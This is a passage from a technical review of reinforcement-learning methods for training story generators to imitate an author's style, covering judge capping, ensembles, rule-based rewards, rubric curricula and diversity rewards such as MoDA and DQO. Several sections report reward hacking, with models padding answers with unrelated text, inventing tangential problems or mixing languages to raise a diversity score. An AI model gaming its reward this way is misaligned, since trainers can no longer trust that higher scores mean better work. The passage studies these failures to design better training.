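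Capping could also remove one cause of narrowing. An opening that raises similarity from 0.80 to 0.82 no longer earns extra style reward, so that reward stops favouring it over other openings. However, the cap does not bring back openings the generator has already stopped using.

### Adding judges or retraining them

An ensemble scores each story with several judges. Suppose three judges give one story 0.80, 0.78 and 0.40, and give another 0.62, 0.60 and 0.61. The first story ranks higher if the scores are averaged, by 0.66 to 0.61. The second ranks higher if only the lowest score counts, by 0.60 to 0.40, because a story then needs a good score from every judge. But if all three judges add 0.1 for a familiar name, a story that uses one gains 0.1 under either rule.

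Fu et al. summarise work by Coste et al. and Eisenstein et al. as showing that ensembles of reward models reduce over-optimisation, but that errors the models share can persist. Shared errors would limit an ensemble of the four Birmingham embedding models, which all learned from the same pairs. A judge used in the reward can also no longer serve as a held-out judge, so at least one should be kept for evaluation.

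WARM takes less compute than running several reward models during training, because it averages their weights into a single model. It did well in Fu and colleagues' comparison, but that result does not show whether errors common to all the original models remained after averaging.

As the generator changes, its stories become less like the judge's training texts. *POLARIS* (Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason for using a prompted language model as its story judge instead of training a reward model. A trainer who wants to keep a style judge could periodically label the generator's latest stories and retrain the judge with them.

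Getting the labels is the difficult part. Authorship records do not help because the same generator wrote every story. Labelling all the stories as failed imitations could teach the judge to detect machine-written text. Readers would have to compare the stories instead, which is slow and expensive.

New labels also cover only the kinds of text the generator still writes. If every story begins the same way, readers' comparisons cannot show whether the judge would score a different opening fairly. Each new judge would also need recalibrating, because a cap of 0.66 might no longer match the scores it gives genuine text. There seems to be no published test of repeated retraining with a style judge.

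### Replacing part of the judge with rules

Programs can check some features of a text, and their results don't depend on how confident the prose sounds. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds a whole reward from such checks. Its method, RLVRR, starts with good reference answers to each prompt. A language model lists the key points of each answer, extracts short keywords for each point, and writes small Python programs to check features such as length and formatting. The reward is the average of a content score from the keywords and a style score from the programs.

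For each key point, the content score is the length of the longest sequence of keywords that appears in the same order in both the reference and the response, divided by the number of keyword matches in whichever text has more. If the reference has "lighthouse, storm, rescue" and a response repeats those three words in that order five times, the score is 3/15, or 0.2. The same response would get full marks under a rule that only checked whether each keyword appeared.

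When Jiang and colleagues tried the simpler rule, the model learned to write very long answers that contained more keywords. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with this rule averaged 17.8 on five instruction-following benchmarks, compared with 28.8 with a learned reward model and 31.1 with the full set of rules.

Only the style checks would suit the Birmingham task. The reference passage has a different plot from the story, so keyword matching would reward the generator for copying the passage's characters and places. The style checks would also need to measure something other than length and formatting, which reveal little about an author's voice. They might measure sentence length, the share of dialogue or the number of semicolons, and accept any value within the range found in the author's own chapters, so that the generator would gain no reward for using more semicolons than Austen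 ever did.

A generator can exploit rules like these by satisfying them in an unintended way, but a person can read the rule and work out what went wrong. Rules can also correct a known flaw in a learned or prompted judge. Rajendhran and colleagues found that shorter stories got inflated scores because they had fewer sentences for the judge to fault. They therefore multiply the reward for a story that is too short by the square root of its length as a fraction of the requested length, with a minimum multiplier of 15%. A story a quarter as long as requested keeps half its reward.

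Jiang and colleagues also checked whether their rules reduced variety. They sampled five responses per prompt and measured Self-BLEU, for which a lower score means less shared wording. The score was 24.0 with RLVRR and 23.9 with the learned reward model, so the responses were about equally varied with both.

### Changing the criteria during training

Trainers can also change what the judge rewards, but only after they notice a problem. Rajendhran and colleagues added a penalty for overwrought language after finding that models optimised for positive qualities such as voice and emotional richness wrote purple prose.

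*Rubric Curriculum RL* changes its criteria on a schedule instead. In an initial test, models trained on one criterion each, such as plot coherence, kept improving on that criterion, but the overall quality of their stories peaked after about 100 steps and then declined. The method therefore adds a criterion every 100 steps until there are 13. The newest criterion gets half the weight, and the earlier ones share the other half equally.

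The generator is a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, and the judge is a frozen copy of it from before training. The generator writes eight stories for each prompt, and the judge compares every pair on each active criterion. A story's reward for a criterion is the share of the other seven stories that it beats. The final reward is the weighted average across the criteria.

Three professionals with experience of creative writing each compared 500 pairs of stories, without knowing which model wrote which. They preferred the trained model's stories to the base model's 70.5% of the time, with moderate agreement between them (Fleiss' κ = 0.55). The curriculum also had the lowest score for repeated word sequences:

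| Model | N-gram repetition score (lower is better) | Entropy after training, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 11.51 | – |
| Fixed rubric | 13.58 | 0.73 |
| Curriculum | 7.52 | 0.93 |

The curriculum alone may not explain the fall in repetition, because the model with the fixed rubric also learned from absolute scores instead of comparisons. The paper separates the two changes for quality, but its repetition scores cover only the three models above. GPT-5.2 judged the quality results. The Elo ratings come from head-to-head comparisons, with the base model set at 1000:

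| Criteria | Type of reward | Win rate against the base model (FictionBench) | Elo rating (Creative Writing V3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Absolute scores | 57.5% | 1210 |
| Fixed | Comparisons | 69.6% | 1195 |
| Added gradually | Absolute scores | 55.7% | 1357 |
| Added gradually | Comparisons | 73.9% | 1577 |

Comparisons account for most of the improvement on FictionBench, while the curriculum seems more important on Creative Writing V3. The order of the criteria did not need careful planning, since three random orders gave FictionBench win rates between 73.9% and 81.0%, at least as good as those from the researchers' own order.

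With this method, adding a KL penalty reduced the FictionBench win rate from 73.9% to 50.5%, no better than the base model. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, however, a larger KL coefficient had improved the win rate. The penalty can prevent exploitation of the judge, but it can also prevent useful learning. The right balance probably depends on how quickly the reward would otherwise become unreliable.

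The lower repetition score is encouraging, but it would not reflect shared plots or reworded openings. One criterion is whether a story begins with an engaging hook, which a generator could satisfy with the same kind of hook every time. The last criterion is originality, but the judge compares only two stories at a time, so it cannot detect that an idea has appeared in hundreds of others.

The curriculum, like the cap, the ensembles and the rules, makes undeserved rewards harder to earn but mostly does not reward variety. If four of the eight stories share a good opening, all four can beat the four that begin differently, and the update will make the shared opening more common.

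## Rewarding variety and widening the prompts

Liu and colleagues blamed the risk of repeated openings on their small set of plots, so the obvious remedy is to train on more plots, which leaves the reward unchanged. A trainer can also change the reward so that a story scores higher if it differs from the others written for the same prompt.

### More plots and more kinds of prompt

More varied prompts help when one opening suits every prompt. In the revised Birmingham version, an opening in Huck's voice that describes no events could do so. If a third of the 1,800 Twain prompts asked for a story told in letters, and another third asked for one that begins in the middle of a quarrel, that opening would fit only about 600 prompts. Adding new plots without changing the format would help less, because the opening suits any plot.

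Some evidence suggests that varying the subjects of prompts is not enough to prevent repetition. In *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama model to write stories of three or four sentences, using a reward for quality alone as their baseline. The 8,000 training prompts had different keywords but the same format. According to GPT-4o-mini's assessment of the results, most of the baseline's stories began much like "An older woman pauses...". This is a language model's impression rather than a count, and it doesn't show how many prompts led to that opening.

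A wider range of prompts also cannot stop a generator from converging on similar stories for the same prompt. A generator trained on 5,000 plots could still learn one fixed opening for each plot.

In one run, *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 10,000 prompts, ranging from ordinary instructions to open-ended questions, and rewarded only quality. Despite this range of prompts, answers to the same prompt became slightly less varied on average. The average distance in meaning between them, measured as 1 minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings, fell from 0.145 to 0.131.

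The study also trained DARLING, a 2025 method that multiplies a measure of quality by a measure of variety, on two sets of 10,000 prompts. Training on prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, produced more varied answers to the creative prompts in a benchmark called NoveltyBench (a distance of 0.335, compared with 0.281 for the other set). Training on the other set produced more varied answers on Infinite-Chat, a collection of open-ended questions (0.203 compared with 0.185), possibly because that set included 2,000 other Infinite-Chat prompts. The choice of prompts clearly matters, but the two sets differ in kind as well as in breadth, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of more varied prompts.

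### Making shared openings worth less

GRPO already samples several stories per prompt, so comparing them costs little. The simplest rule divides each story's score by the number of stories in the group that share its opening. The table applies this rule and two gentler ones to four stories, the first three of which share an opening:

| Story | Score | Divided by number sharing | Divided by fifth root of number sharing | Bonus for rarity, with a quality gate |
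|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.79 | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| C | 0.78 | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Under the simple rule, the weakest story, D, gets by far the highest reward. It is the only one above the group's mean of 0.35, so the update makes D more likely and the three better stories less likely.

Dividing by the fifth root of three, about 1.25, keeps A in first place. D would need a score above 0.64 to win, compared with above 0.80 without any adjustment.

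The last column adds a bonus of 0.3 divided by the number of stories sharing the opening, but only for stories that pass a quality gate by scoring at least 0.70. D scores 0.60, so it gets no bonus. If it had scored 0.72, its reward would have been 1.02 and it would have won. The gate therefore lets a different opening win only if the story is good enough. It would not work with plain division, because D's score would not be divided and would still beat the others' divided scores.

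### Inverse probability scaling

Sinha and colleagues use a slight variant of the simple rule, called inverse probability scaling. They divide each reward by the outcome's share of the group, so A's reward is divided by 3/4 and D's by 1/4. This multiplies every figure in the third column by four and leaves the order unchanged.

D's advantage lasts only while its opening is rare. In Sinha and colleagues' model of training, the logit of opening i, the number that determines its probability, changes at the rate

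r_i − p_i × (r_1 + r_2 + … + r_K)

Here r is an opening's reward, p is its probability and K is the number of openings. The rate is zero when each opening's probability equals its share of the total reward. If one opening scores 0.79 on average and another 0.60, the generator would settle at about 57% and 43%. Two equally good openings would end up equally common, even if one was much more common at the start.

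Proportional shares give mediocre openings too much weight, though. If five openings score 0.80 and a hundred score 0.40, the five good ones would begin only 9% of the stories. The Birmingham judge would have this problem because it gives even passages by different authors an average raw similarity of about 0.36. Subtracting 0.35 from every score first would raise the good openings' share to 31%. In ordinary GRPO, subtracting a constant changes nothing, because the algorithm subtracts the group's mean anyway.

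The method's large gains in the reasoning tests described earlier depended on the settings, so a trainer could not just copy the best ones to another task. On the causal-inference task, scaling with groups of 4 found 17.6% of the valid answers, barely more than ordinary GRPO's 16.0%. The best result, 43.9%, came from groups of 16 in which any share below 20% counted as 20%, a floor that limits the boost for rare answers. With the same floor and groups of 32, the figure dropped to 25.6%.

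The tests covered grids, reasoning problems and molecules, where a program can tell whether two outcomes are the same. Two 1,500-word stories are almost never identical. If each of sixteen stories counts as its own outcome, the method multiplies every reward by sixteen, which doesn't change how the stories rank. The trainer therefore has to decide which openings count as the same, and under a strict definition a generator could make an opening count as different just by changing a name.

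A model's output may also vary in one respect and remain repetitive in another. In Sinha and colleagues' test with two equally rewarded endpoints, scaling kept both in use, but the model reached each by only a few paths. Stories could likewise begin differently but follow the same few plots.

GX-Chen and colleagues' formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which keeps the reference model's ratio between equally rewarded openings, points to another correction. To make such openings equally common, a trainer could give every story above a quality threshold the same basic reward, then add

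β × log(probability of the commonest opening / probability of this opening)

with both probabilities taken from the reference model. In the earlier example of nine dialogue openings to every landscape, the landscape opening needs a bonus of 0.077 at β = 0.035 and 0.0011 at β = 0.0005. At the smaller value, the bonus would have to be extremely precise. An error of 0.001 would make one opening more than seven times as common as the other, while at β = 0.035 the same error would change the ratio by only 3%. GRPO's penalty may also behave differently from the one in the formula, which would change the bonus required.

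### A quality gate with a nearest-neighbour reward

The method in *Forty Shades of Blue*, called MoDA, measures how different answers are without first sorting them into types. Before training, the original model writes five answers to each prompt and a reward model scores them. These scores set a separate quality threshold for each prompt:

threshold = lowest score + α × (highest score − mean score)

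Suppose the five scores are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, and α is 0.5. The threshold is then 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.5, well below the original model's mean of 5. With these numbers, the gate would stop poor answers but not preserve average quality.

During training, the generator writes six answers to the prompt, each with a different instruction from "You are role 1" to "You are role 6". The numbers have no set meaning, so the model has to learn what to do with them. An embedding model then compares the answers, and each one's diversity score is

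(1 − similarity to the most similar other answer) / 2

An answer that fails the threshold gets no reward for being different. Every answer also receives a quality reward that levels off at high scores, and is penalised if it is too long, switches language or mentions the role number. GRPO then trains on the total.

This score uses each answer's distance from its nearest neighbour, so two near-copies don't earn a reward for being far from a third answer. But its weight was 100, compared with 1 for the quality reward, so once an answer has passed the gate, making it more different probably raises its total reward much more than making it better.

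The results on NoveltyBench show the consequences. Its prompts include one for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. Utility is the benchmark's measure of quality, which gives most weight to good, distinct answers that appear early:

| Starting model | Distance before | Distance after | Utility before | Utility after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.224 | 0.470 | 4.58 | 5.47 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning before it answers | 0.258 | 0.800 | 4.90 | 3.39 |
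| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.312 | 0.392 | 4.80 | 6.17 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.408 | 0.521 | 4.14 | 2.70 |

Variety rose every time, while utility rose for two models and fell for two. Because distinct answers raise utility, the falls suggest a considerable loss of quality. In the second row, the average similarity between answers to the same prompt dropped to 0.20, which is suspiciously low for stories about the same girl and dog.

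*Forty Shades of Blue* describes its method as better than every baseline for both quality and variety on Infinite-Chat. But the quality figure in that comparison is the model's average accuracy on seven general benchmarks, including school mathematics and multiple-choice questions, which the model answered without role numbers. The figure therefore does not measure how good the varied answers were.

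The evidence for the gate itself is stronger. In shorter runs, the researchers compared MoDA with a version that added the quality and diversity rewards together without a gate. They then measured accuracy on the general benchmarks with the role numbers included:

| Reward | Distance between answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Added, diversity weight 1 | 0.204 | 68.0% |
| Added, diversity weight 10 | 0.976 | 5.7% |
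| Added, diversity weight 100 | 0.970 | 5.4% |
| MoDA, diversity weight 100 | 0.257 | 71.6% |

The model remained usable at a weight of 100 with the gate, but without it a weight of 10 made the model nearly useless. The numbered roles seem to matter less than the gate, since training with only one role gave a distance of 0.239 and an accuracy of 69.9%.

Rewards for variety can have stricter conditions when answers can be checked. *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to reword solutions to maths problems. A rewrite earned a reward for variety only if its answer was right and its reasoning sound, and it was compared only with other rewrites that met both conditions. MoDA instead compares each answer with all the others in its group, so a good story can lose its reward because a bad one resembles it.

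### Rewarding the variety of the whole group

Chen and colleagues reward the variety of the whole group. Their method, DQO, calculates the determinant of a table of similarities between every pair of responses. For two responses with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s², which is 1 if they are unrelated and 0 if they are identical. For larger groups, it is the square of the volume that the responses' vectors span. A response's diversity reward is the logarithm of the group's determinant with that response included, minus the logarithm without it. One exact duplicate would reduce the determinant to zero, so DQO adds 1 to each diagonal entry of the table to keep the logarithm finite.

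In the four-story example, suppose the embedding model compares only the openings and scores D's as unrelated to the other three. The diversity reward is then 0.29 each for A, B and C, and 0.69 for D. Adding it at full weight gives A a total of 1.09 and D 1.29, so the weakest story wins again. At a quarter of the weight, A leads with 0.87 to D's 0.77. Their totals are equal at a weight of about 0.49.

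The group compared the determinant with a reward for average distance by asking models to recommend a city 100 times:

| Reward | Different cities | Most common city | Effective number of cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 2 | Tokyo, 97% | 1.1 |
| Quality and average distance | 4 | New Orleans, 48% | 2.6 |
| Quality and determinant | 11 | Budapest, 45% | 3.4 |

The effective number is calculated from the chance that two answers match, as in the earlier example with openings. With average distance, New Orleans and Asheville made up 85% of the answers, because two well-separated clusters are enough to score highly. The determinant did better, but seven of its eleven cities appeared only once, so counting the cities overstates the improvement.

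GPT-4o-mini rated the variety of the short stories at 0.8 for DQO and 0.4 for the quality-only model. People also found DQO's responses more varied in a small study of 18 prompts from four tasks. Their average rating was 0.66, where 0.5 means no preference. The human and automatic ratings have a correlation of only about 0.4 across the 18 pairs listed by Chen and colleagues, who describe them as highly correlated. The human ratings are the better evidence, but they measure only variety.

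### How generators exploit rewards for variety

A diversity reward is another proxy, so a generator can exploit it too. Chen and colleagues saw this when they trained a model on school mathematics and rewarded only the correct final answer and variety. The model learned to solve the problem and then add irrelevant text, which made its responses look different from each other. In one example, it correctly solved a problem about counting coins, then went on to an unrelated question about powers of five.

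The group tried multiplying the diversity reward by the response's similarity to the prompt, but the model then added text that was only superficially related. For example, after working out the length of Bobby's lunch breaks, it invented a problem about walking Bobby's dog. The model stopped exploiting the reward when a reward model scored the whole response instead of just the answer.

A story generator could do the same by inserting an unrelated paragraph, a dream or a change of setting. The style judge might not penalise the paragraph if it sounded like Dickens, so the content grader would have to detect it. A trainer could also compare only the first 50 words of each story, which would remove the incentive to add irrelevant material after that point.

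*Forty Shades of Blue* reports that its models sometimes mixed languages to increase their diversity reward, and that GLM-4-9B needed a much larger penalty for this than the others. GLM-4-9B also learned to begin answers with stock phrases such as "As a model...". The researchers attribute this to the quality reward, which favours long answers. Removing these phrases raised the model's utility from 2.74 to 3.30, still below the 4.14 it had before training. A few shared words hardly change the embedding of a whole answer, so the diversity reward did little to discourage such phrases.

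### The same openings under every prompt

All these rewards compare outputs for the same prompt, so they do not stop a generator from reusing the same openings across prompts. With MoDA's six roles, a generator could learn six very different openings and use each once per prompt. The six stories for each prompt would earn a high diversity reward, but across 200 plots each opening would begin a sixth of the stories. The study found that some roles developed recognisable habits, but it did not measure how often their openings recurred.

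Two examples suggest that patterns can persist after this kind of training. When asked to name a well-received book, the original Qwen model gave *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. After training, the six roles gave six different books, but four were *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*. GPT-4o-mini's review of DQO's short stories praised their varied names and professions but noted that they tended to be about retired people looking back on their lives.

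A record of past openings could detect such patterns. Suppose the trainer keeps the openings of the last 3,200 stories, or 200 groups of sixteen. An opening that appears once in each group looks unique within that group, but the record would contain 200 copies of it. The reward could then include a penalty that rises with the number of copies.

This would work only while the stories in a group still differ. If all sixteen begin the same way, they all receive the same penalty, and GRPO removes it when it subtracts the group's mean. The memory would therefore have to be in place before the generator settles on one opening. It would also make the reward change over time. A generator could drop an opening until it was no longer in the memory and then return to it, or it could move on to ever stranger openings because the good ones were penalised. A quality gate would limit the move to stranger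 openings but not the return to old ones.

### How much repetition belongs to a style

Penalising every repeated pattern would also penalise good imitation, because authors repeat themselves. Five of Jane Austen's six completed novels name a character or a family in the first sentence. A generator that did this in most of its stories would be following her habit. But Austen never began two novels with the same sentence, so a hundred stories that open with the same joke about a universally acknowledged truth would not be in her style as a set, even if each one was convincing on its own.

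This suggests treating exact wording and general patterns differently. A trainer could penalise any opening sentence that recurs almost word for word, but penalise a pattern, such as naming a character or starting with the weather, only when the generator uses it more often than the author does. In the earlier example, Hardy starts a tenth of his chapters with a time of day. The trainer would not penalise a generator that did so in 8% of its stories, and would penalise one that did so in 25% only for the extra 15 percentage points.

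The author's rate is hard to estimate. A novel has only one opening, and *Pride and Prejudice* is the Austen novel that names nobody in its first sentence. Chapter openings are a rough substitute. For many patterns, the trainer would have to choose an acceptable rate with little evidence.

The choice of embedding model also affects how much rewarding variety conflicts with rewarding style. If a diversity reward used the style judge's own vectors, it would push stories apart while the style reward pulled them towards the same reference passage. Two stories that each have a similarity of 0.9 to that passage must have a similarity of at least 0.62 to each other. At 0.66, the cap suggested earlier for the style reward, there is almost no such limit, which is another reason to use a cap. *Forty Shades of Blue* and Chen and colleagues both measured variety with a general-purpose sentence-embedding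 model, which should respond more to events and settings than to an author's voice.

The right amount of variety also depends on how people use the generator. Someone who wants a single story in Austen's style gains nothing from variety across drafts, and may get a slightly worse story if training gave up some quality for it. Someone choosing among ten drafts, or editing a collection, needs the stories to differ. MoDA allows for both uses because the user can leave out the role numbers when one good answer is enough.
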